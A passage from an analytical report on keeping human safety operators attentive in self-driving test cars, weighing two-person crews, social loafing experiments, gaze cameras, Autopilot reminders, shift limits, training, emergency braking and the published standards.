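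These results show that any tendency to leave the work to a partner was too weak to cancel the advantage of having two people. They don't show that having a partner made anyone pay closer attention, because two people can catch more signals than one even if neither improves. If each independently catches 80 percent of signals, together they will catch 96 percent.

The passengers in most 2018 test cars watched a display of the software's output instead of the road. This made them worse at spotting obvious hazards, but it might have helped them notice errors the driver couldn't see, such as the software mistaking a pedestrian for a car. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg for about four seconds. A passenger looking at the right part of a suitable display might have noticed the problem before the car's behavior revealed it.

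Social pressure could keep the driver attentive even if the passenger never sees a hazard. In Claypoole and Szalma's *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* (2018), 100 people did a 24-minute monitoring task, either alone or with someone who appeared to be working independently. Those with company gave fewer false alarms and found the work less demanding. The abstract reports no increase in detections. In a test car, a false alarm is a needless intervention, so having fewer of them would benefit the engineers more than pedestrians.

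People are less likely to pick up a phone when a colleague is watching. This seems to be the most important kind of pressure for safety operators, but none of these experiments tested it. The volunteers had nothing like a phone to tempt them, so the studies probably understate this effect. The effect also depends on the colleague, since two operators who both think the phone rule is silly could watch a show together.

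A second operator might also relieve the monotony. *The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers* found that paired observers were less distressed after the task than people who had worked alone, and Garcia and colleagues found the same. In Garcia's study, team members worked harder than single operators, but the later study found no difference in workload. Being less distressed does not necessarily make operators notice more, but an operator who finds the shift bearable may have less reason to look for entertainment.

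If operators miss signals because the job is too dull, talking to a colleague should help by keeping them awake. But conversation also competes for attention, as listening for the telephone did in Mackworth's clock test. It may be safer for two operators to swap seats, as the Mi-Link bus operators did, so that each gets a break from watching the road, while a single operator has to stop the car to rest.

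### Experiments in which a partner did not help

People often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka describes in the NASA report discussed below, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. If safety operators behave the same way, adding a second one could improve monitoring only slightly.

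Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each participant did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and opened and closed valves to change a coolant. They also supervised automation that assessed a series of reaction chambers and indicated what it would do about each. To check an assessment, participants had to click on two readings and compare them with it. If they did nothing for 5 seconds, the next chamber came up.

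The instructions led some participants to believe that they alone were responsible for checking the automation. The others met a partner beforehand and learned that both would check the same chambers and that only their joint result would count. Movable walls kept the partners from seeing each other's screens, and the researchers told them not to talk. The automation assessed 144 chambers over about 48 minutes without making a mistake.

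| | Chambers fully checked, out of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59 |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 19 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer chambers than people working alone. They also checked slightly less over time, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pairs were clearly ahead of people working alone only in the first two of the twelve 4-minute blocks, and the gap almost disappeared in all but one of the later blocks.

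Cymek and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that loafing "fully" cancelled the gain from a second person. They base this on the difference between 125 and 112 not being statistically significant, but the pairs left 40 percent fewer chambers unchecked, and with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. In their discussion, they write more carefully that loafing can "largely" cancel the gain.

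People working alone left 22 percent of chambers unchecked, or 32 out of 144. If two people had each worked that carefully and independently, both would have skipped the same chamber about 5 percent of the time (0.22 × 0.22), leaving 7 unchecked. The real pairs left 19. A partner therefore reduced the number of unchecked chambers by 13 instead of a possible 25, so loafing removed an estimated half of the potential benefit.

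*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Other participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

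The effect of individual feedback is encouraging for test fleets because a camera in the car lets a company assess each operator separately. Uber had such a camera before the Tempe crash, but its operators had little reason to expect feedback from it. A second operator may help least when a company relies on that person instead of reviewing its video.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested a division of labor more like the one in a test car. She had 48 students fly a simulated aircraft alone and another 48 fly with a co-pilot. The pilot steered with a joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving 75 two-digit multiplication problems, and could respond to an event only by telling the pilot. An automated aid announced nearly every event that needed a response but missed six.

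In Skitka's simulator study, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither having a co-pilot nor being warned beforehand about the tendency to miss such events made a significant difference. Time pressure can't fully explain the misses, because the gauges stayed in the danger zone for 10 seconds. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and single pilots, so a modest benefit from a co-pilot is possible.

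The drone-monitoring studies and the loafing experiments probably had different results because the tasks were different. The people looking for drones on a collision course only had to watch. The people in the chemical plant were busy with other work, and checking the automation took deliberate effort, which they could avoid by leaving it to a partner. A driver who only has to watch the road is more like the people looking for drones, while a passenger with a laptop is more like those in the chemical plant. Loafing is therefore more likely to make the passenger an unreliable lookout than to make the driver careless.

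A test car also differs from the laboratory in ways that should reduce loafing. The two operators sit within arm's reach, can see where the other is looking, and know which of them is responsible for taking over. But they work together for months instead of 48 minutes, and the chemical-plant experiment suggests that loafing grows with time.

### How much safer two people could be

Suppose that each person in the car misses 10 percent of hazards. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only 1 percent of the time:

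0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But hazards that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing. Both people may also be laughing at the same joke, or may both trust the car to stop. If p is the share of hazards that each person misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each operator misses 10 percent of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second operator then catches 45 percent of the first operator's misses, instead of the 90 percent expected if their misses were independent.

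Even this assumes that the crew avoids every hazard either person notices. A passenger without controls has to speak first, and the driver has to understand and react. Suppose the passenger needs 1 second to see the hazard and realize the car isn't responding, and half a second to shout. Operators in California's early records took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert from the car. At that rate, the driver would take control after about 2.3 seconds. That is within the 2.7 seconds calculated from the NTSB's inputs for Tempe, but longer than the NTSB's own figure of 1.9 seconds. A driver who first has to look up from a phone would probably take longer.

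If the car fails without warning, a second operator can at least shout, and people respond much more reliably to a failure when something alerts them to it. A second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's, would save the time it takes to shout, but it would also let a nervous second operator stop the car needlessly.

The table shows how these assumptions affect the result. In the last column, the driver manages to act on only half of the passenger's warnings about hazards the driver had missed.

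| | Each person misses | Both miss | Crew fails to act if half the warnings work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Independent misses, but each person finds 25% fewer hazards because of loafing | 32.5% | 10.6% | 21.5% |

A driver working alone would miss 10 percent. If the two operators loafed as much as people did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the pair would miss slightly more than a lone driver even if every warning worked, and more than twice as much if only half did. The pair does so badly in the second case because the driver has become less careful and the passenger can't fully make up for it.

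Smaller amounts of loafing do much less damage. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by Cymek and colleagues, used a 15 percent loss of individual reliability as an example. With that loss, each person would miss 23.5 percent of hazards, and both would miss 5.5 percent, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. If every warning works, the pair is better than one person as long as each misses less than about 32 percent, the square root of 10 percent.

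These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has published the probability that one operator misses a hazard, let alone the correlation between two operators' misses. They show how much depends on whether the driver becomes less careful. Companies can protect against this by making the driver solely responsible for watching the road, as Uber did after the crash, and treating anything the passenger spots as a bonus.

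### Monitors in the passenger seat and in following cars

By 2026, robotaxi companies were more often asking when to go from one person to none. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, a single employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car. From there, the monitor could tell the car to stop or pull over but could not reach the pedals or steer normally. Later that year, Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat for trips on highways.

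A monitor in the passenger seat has the same difficulty as the second member of a two-person crew, but has no driver to warn. Stopping the car is the right response to many failures on a slow street. It would have helped the Mountain View driver much less than steering, though, and stopping in a highway lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind. Putting the monitor in the passenger seat shows the public a car without a driver, but somewhat limits the monitor's ability to intervene.

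In January 2026 Tesla started offering some rides in Austin with no employee on board, and at first other Teslas followed at least some of these cars. Someone in a following car can help after a breakdown or a crash, but is badly placed to prevent a crash. The test car blocks part of their view of the road ahead, much as the lead car hid the garbage bag from the drivers on Volvo's test track. They also can't take control of the test car unless the company has given them a remote control, and they may be driving the following car themselves.

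Other companies have removed operators one location or one step at a time. Mi-Link let its operators choose to work alone once they felt ready. Nuro removed its operators in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, while Waymo was still using them in cities that were new to it.

Removing the last operator increases uncorrected failures much more than going from two operators to one. With a correlation of 0.5 and warnings that always work, the two-person crew in the example misses 5.5 percent of failures. A single operator misses 10 percent, nearly twice as many. With no operator, every failure goes uncorrected, which is ten times as many as with one.

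A good crew's safety record is a poor guide to how the car will do without operators. If two excellent operators miss 1 percent of failures, a fleet with one uncorrected failure in a million miles would have one every 10,000 miles without them. To decide whether the car is ready, the company has to count the failures the crew caught as well as the crashes.

### Comparing crews on the road

The case for a second person in a test car is plausible but indirect. None of the experiments on partners took place in a test car, and the NTSB based its objections to Uber's change on reasoning about the job, not on a measured comparison of one-person and two-person crews.

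Uber was in a good position to compare one operator with two because it had cabin cameras and switched from two people to one within about two months, while driving many of the same streets. Reviewers could have measured how often and how long drivers looked away in the weeks before and after the switch. The spot checks that caught 18 operators using phones covered both arrangements, but the NTSB doesn't report how many of the 18 were working alone.

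Crash or disengagement rates would be a poor substitute for video. Under a policy like Waymo's, pairs test new software in new cities while single operators drive validated cars on familiar roads. The pairs would have more disengagements, and perhaps more crashes, even if they were far more attentive. A fair test would randomly assign one or two operators to the same cars and routes, then compare where the drivers look and how many staged or real failures each crew misses.

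## Tests of measures to keep operators attentive

By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each test car and changed its cameras, working hours, training and brakes. The table shows the main changes, as the NTSB described them.

| | Before the Tempe crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the operator | Recorded video that supervisors rarely watched | Chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor |
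| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Required break | After 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| Training | At least 3 weeks | At least 3 weeks, including 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, with annual recertification |
| Phone ban | One item in a policy booklet | A separate policy that each operator acknowledged |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |

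The NTSB concluded only that Uber had begun to address its failings. It gave no figures for how often operators looked away before and after the changes, so there is no evidence there that the changes worked. Uber had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and was driving a one-mile loop, so even a perfect record could not have shown which change helped.

### Cameras that sound an alert

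Uber's new system, from the company Nauto, had one camera facing the road and another facing the operator. When the system sent a report, the supervisor watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

A chime alone might not have saved Elaine Herzberg. Vasquez's last look down began about 6 seconds before impact, and she had to be braking hard by about 1.1 seconds before impact. A chime 3 seconds into that look would have left her at most 1.9 seconds to look up, notice Herzberg and react. A chime after 5 seconds would have come at about the moment she looked up anyway.

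Alerts earlier in the trip could have done more. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who learned of this promptly could have ordered her off the road. Vasquez might also have put the phone away if she had known that each long look down would be reported.

The Volvo test-track experiment supports the idea that alerts prevent very long looks away from the road. But many drivers who had reminders still hit the object, so an alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without making the driver act.

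### A month of reminders from Autopilot

Drivers may also learn to satisfy an alert without paying more attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) used recordings from MIT's driving study to follow 14 people who had never used partial automation before, as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS funded the analysis.

Autopilot in these cars measured attention by the force on the steering wheel, not by tracking the driver's eyes. Its warnings began with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for up to 15 seconds, it added a tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone. At that point the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

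The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every 3 miles. They responded to 98 percent of the reminders at the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

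As the month went on, the drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. They kept their hands off the wheel more, and by the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They usually cancelled a reminder by nudging the wheel, and 126 times they did so with a knee or another part of the body. In the seconds around silent reminders, they spent 9 percentage points more of their time on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating.

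The drivers' looks down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points around silent reminders, but their looks at the car's screen fell by 8, so the share of time they spent watching the road barely changed. The abstract mentions only the 9-point increase. The drivers had learned how to cancel the reminders, but there is little sign that they watched the road more or less.

The silent reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen where the message appeared. Drivers watched the road 77 percent of the time before a reminder and 56 percent during it. A chime like Uber's should distract operators less, since they have nothing to read.

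The study had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues examined only the seconds around each reminder, so it is unknown what the drivers did during the rest of their trips. The researchers also lacked usable glance data for about a third of the silent reminders.

More frequent looks away can still be an improvement if they are shorter. If a driver has to look back within 2 seconds to correct a failure, two 10-second looks away include 16 seconds in which a failure would be noticed too late. Ten 3-second looks take the driver's eyes off the road for longer overall but include only 10 such seconds. A camera that tracks the eyes encourages shorter, more frequent looks, but a steering sensor does not, because a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up.

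### Lockouts and the 2023 recall

Four of the 14 drivers ignored reminders long enough to be locked out. There were 16 lockouts, 12 of them involving the same driver. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out are effective deterrents, because lockouts became rare by the end of the month. This is plausible, particularly because owners in the earlier IIHS survey disliked lockouts far more than reminders. But most of the evidence comes from one driver, who might have improved anyway.

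Some drivers may have misunderstood the system. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began, perhaps without realizing that Autopilot could not detect a hand resting there. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within 2 seconds.

A test fleet could impose a similar penalty by making an operator drive manually after repeated long looks away. The company would lose test miles, which would give managers a reason to find out why an operator kept losing concentration. The lost miles would also tempt managers to make the camera less strict.

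The Teslas in the study ran software from 2021 and 2022, so the results can't show whether the stronger alerts that Tesla introduced in its December 2023 recall work better. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received it. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

With about two million cars recalled, some would have crashed even if the new alerts had halved the time drivers spent looking away, so crashes after the recall do not prove that the remedy failed. A fair test would compare where the same owners looked while using Autopilot before and after the update, but nobody appears to have published one.

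### Video review and phone rules

Before the crash, Uber occasionally checked video of its operators and caught 18 of them using phones, so checking video does expose violations. It probably deters violations only if operators expect someone to watch.

Supervisors would need to watch a manageable amount of video. If they had reviewed a random 1 percent of laps, there would still have been a 48 percent chance that they saw none of Vasquez's 73 laps (0.99^73). At 5 percent, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Uber had about 16 operators for each supervisor in Tempe, and 5 percent of a four-hour shift is 12 minutes, so a supervisor would need a little over three hours to check 16 shifts, and less with software that picks out long looks away from the road.

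Random checks are still useful alongside automatic camera reports, because a camera can miss lapses. Ford's system rated the Philadelphia driver attentive although she was probably looking at a phone held up in her line of sight to the road. The outside reviewers whom Uber hired after the Tempe crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks. The NTSB adds that regular review could also help with coaching and show whether operators keep their hands over the wheel.

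The evidence for this kind of feedback is indirect. In the control-room experiments, expecting individual feedback seemed to prevent loafing, but the participants were not supervising cars.

An unenforced phone ban worked poorly at Uber, and some Google volunteers were inattentive despite having promised in writing to pay attention. Uber later required operators to acknowledge the ban separately, so they could no longer claim not to know about it, but probably few had thought they were allowed to watch television.

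Keeping the phone out of reach has much better support, because the complacency experiments showed that people monitor reliable automation badly when they have something else to do. AVSC bans personal devices for the co-driver as well while the car is driving itself. Its guidance also limits conversation to operating the car safely, which may be a mistake if talking helps operators stay awake.

### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

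Uber's shorter shifts could help other operators, even though long hours did not contribute to the Tempe crash. However, a break after 2 hours is probably later than ideal.

If operators' attention declines mostly in the first half hour, as it did in Mackworth's clock test, an operator who drives for 4.5 hours without a break spends 89 percent of that time past the decline. A break every 2 hours lowers the share only to 75 percent. Changing seats with a colleague every half hour would lower it further. Neither breaks nor seat changes help with drivers who look away as soon as the automation comes on, as Tesla owners did.

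The federal limits that AVSC recommends as models are much looser than Uber's 4-hour limit. They allow 8 or 9 hours of flight time for pilots, 10 or 11 hours at the wheel for bus and truck drivers, and 12 hours for train crews. Regulators wrote these limits mainly to prevent exhaustion, and most of the workers they cover have more to do than a safety operator in a good test car.

Fatigue from lack of sleep is different from the decline in attention over half an hour of watching, and a short break won't cure it. Before the crash, Uber's only written guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo in which it told supervisors to let tired operators go home without punishment. The company later based a full policy on the North American Fatigue Management Program, which covers night driving, irregular sleep and training.

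In 2022, Waymo published a framework for preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue among its test drivers. According to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), the company combines driver-monitoring cameras with frequent breaks, training in the signs of fatigue, and self-assessments before, during and after a shift. The self-assessments are probably the weakest part, because drivers in the Macquarie experiment misjudged their awareness.

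### Training and added tasks

Uber's 30 hours of instruction covered distracted driving, fatigue, emergency maneuvers, the limits of the software and communication between the two operators. But more training would not have helped Vasquez see a pedestrian while she was looking at her phone. She had passed the old course, and the NTSB ruled out inadequate experience or knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

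Staged failures are more likely to help an operator who is watching the road but waits too long to act. AVSC allows practice on closed courses and, for the most dangerous failures, in simulators, but it says companies should never stage failures on public roads. It also wants random attention tests during training to teach operators to notice when their minds wander. The idea is reasonable, but AVSC cites no trial of it.

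Experiments on training have had mixed results. Practice with frequent signals helped people in laboratory monitoring tasks, but neither the class nor the earlier drift clearly helped the Volvo drivers. The results suggest that a company should have operators correct staged failures repeatedly, rather than only describing the failures or letting the car recover by itself.

Some companies have also considered giving operators tasks. Axios reported that Waymo has proposed small ones during long periods of inactivity, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel. These are meant to check the operator's mental and physical responses, so they test alertness more than they relieve boredom.

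An operator could press a button while looking at a phone, just as Autopilot drivers nudged the wheel with a knee. A better task would require looking at the road, such as calling out every stopped vehicle. The company could compare the calls with the car's sensor log to measure how many obvious hazards operators noticed, though not how well they judged what the car would do. The company would need to test the task before using it widely, because extra mental demand helped people in vigilance experiments only up to a point.

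### Emergency braking as a backstop

Automatic emergency braking limits the harm of a lapse but does not make the operator more attentive. Mueller and colleagues, citing earlier research by one of them, list it among the features that prevent certain types of crashes.

The Volvo system that Uber had disabled in Tempe could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, according to the NTSB. With a 28 mph reduction, a car traveling at 45 mph would hit a pedestrian at 17 mph, with about a seventh of the energy it would have had without braking. Volvo's simulation of the crash seems optimistic given these limits, because even in the three runs where the car hit Herzberg, it slowed from about 44 mph to under 10, a larger reduction than either limit allows.

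Uber also changed its own software so that the car braked immediately in an emergency, even when braking could only soften the impact. The braking force could now build up four times as fast. With the same maximum force, immediate braking in Tempe would then have slowed the car by about 16 mph instead of about 8. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

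In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other failures, since the engineers had already studied this one and corrected the errors behind it.

Emergency braking is also unreliable against some of the hazards that distracted drivers have hit. Tesla's system did not recognize the Mountain View barrier, and Ford did not expect its system to activate for a stopped car when approaching at highway speed at night. Emergency braking is therefore a better safeguard on city streets than on highways.

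### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they work, starting with the strongest. The ranking does not show which measure would have the largest effect.

| Measure | Raises attention or limits harm? | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Limits harm | Crash studies and track tests | High speeds and unusual obstacles |
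| Removing phones and other side tasks | Raises attention | Controlled laboratory experiments | Tests with working operators |
| Gaze cameras with alerts | Both, by discouraging long looks and cutting them short | Volvo's test track | Whether operators miss fewer failures |
| Regular breaks | Raises attention | Laboratory monitoring tasks | The right interval for a test car |
| Training with staged failures | Raises attention and may speed up the response | Laboratory practice with frequent signals | How long the benefit lasts |
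| Supervisors' review of video | Raises attention, if operators expect it | Experiments with individual feedback | Comparisons before and after |
| Added tasks | May raise attention | Mixed laboratory results | Trials in test cars |
| A phone rule without enforcement | Little sign of either | Operators broke Uber's rule | Evidence that it changes behavior |

Video review might matter more in practice than its position suggests, because a company needs a way to enforce its phone ban. Uber's system combined a gaze camera with video review, which may well work better than either measure alone.

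The two types of measure also work well together. If the car fails F times per mile, the operator misses a share m of the failures, and emergency braking deals with a share b of those misses, the rate of uncorrected failures is:

F × m × (1 − b)

Suppose the car fails once every 1,000 miles and the operator misses 10 percent of failures, so that one failure goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If cameras and a phone ban halve the misses, the interval rises to 20,000 miles. If automatic braking then handles half of the remaining misses, it rises to 40,000 miles. As the software improves, operators are likely to get bored and miss a larger share of failures, a problem automatic braking doesn't have.

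### What current guidance requires

The published standards for safety operators recommend most of these measures, but none of these standards is a law. AVSC's 2019 practice, the most detailed on attention, recommends that companies either use a system that warns the operator in real time or review trip data periodically. It also recommends mature technology for the monitoring system, so that a company isn't testing an unproven camera along with an unproven car.

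SAE International (2020) updated J3018, its guidance for testing prototypes on public roads, to incorporate AVSC's practice, and reclassified the document as a recommended practice. In Britain, BSI's *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (PAS 1884, 2021) covers selection, training, skills tests and refresher courses. A companion specification, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, covers when a company can rely on an operator as a safety measure. The operator must be able to intervene appropriately, including in an emergency.

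| Document | Latest version found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AVSC's practice for test drivers | November 2019 | Voluntary |
| SAE International, J3018 | December 2020 | Voluntary recommended practice |
| BSI, PAS 1884 | November 2021 | Guidance |
| Waymo's fatigue framework | August 2022 | The company's own proposal |
| Uber's guidelines for partners | December 2025 | Examples for companies seeking to use its platform |
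| SAE International, J3300/3 | July 2026 | Voluntary certification of individual drivers |

Binding duties come mainly from state law and permit conditions, such as California's, rather than from these recommendations. An employer can also make any of the recommendations a condition of the job.

Certification and audits alone cannot fill the gap in evidence. J3300/3 certifies a driver's skills in an examination, when the driver has every reason to concentrate. AVSC announced in December 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Such an audit can confirm that a company has suitable procedures, but it cannot show how many failures its operators miss. AVSC's newest practice on human factors, AVSC (2026), is for remote assistants, who help driverless cars from elsewhere.

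Uber now offers other companies' self-driving cars on its platform, and Uber (2025) lists the safety information it expects from those companies. Its examples of measures for safety operators include cameras with real-time alerts, mandatory breaks, maximum hours and a ban on handheld devices. But Uber sets no limits of its own in the guidelines, not even the 4-hour shift limit it adopted after the Tempe crash, and it does not verify the evidence behind a partner's safety plan. Partners report collisions, traffic citations and complaints every month, but Uber does not specifically ask them how often operators looked away.
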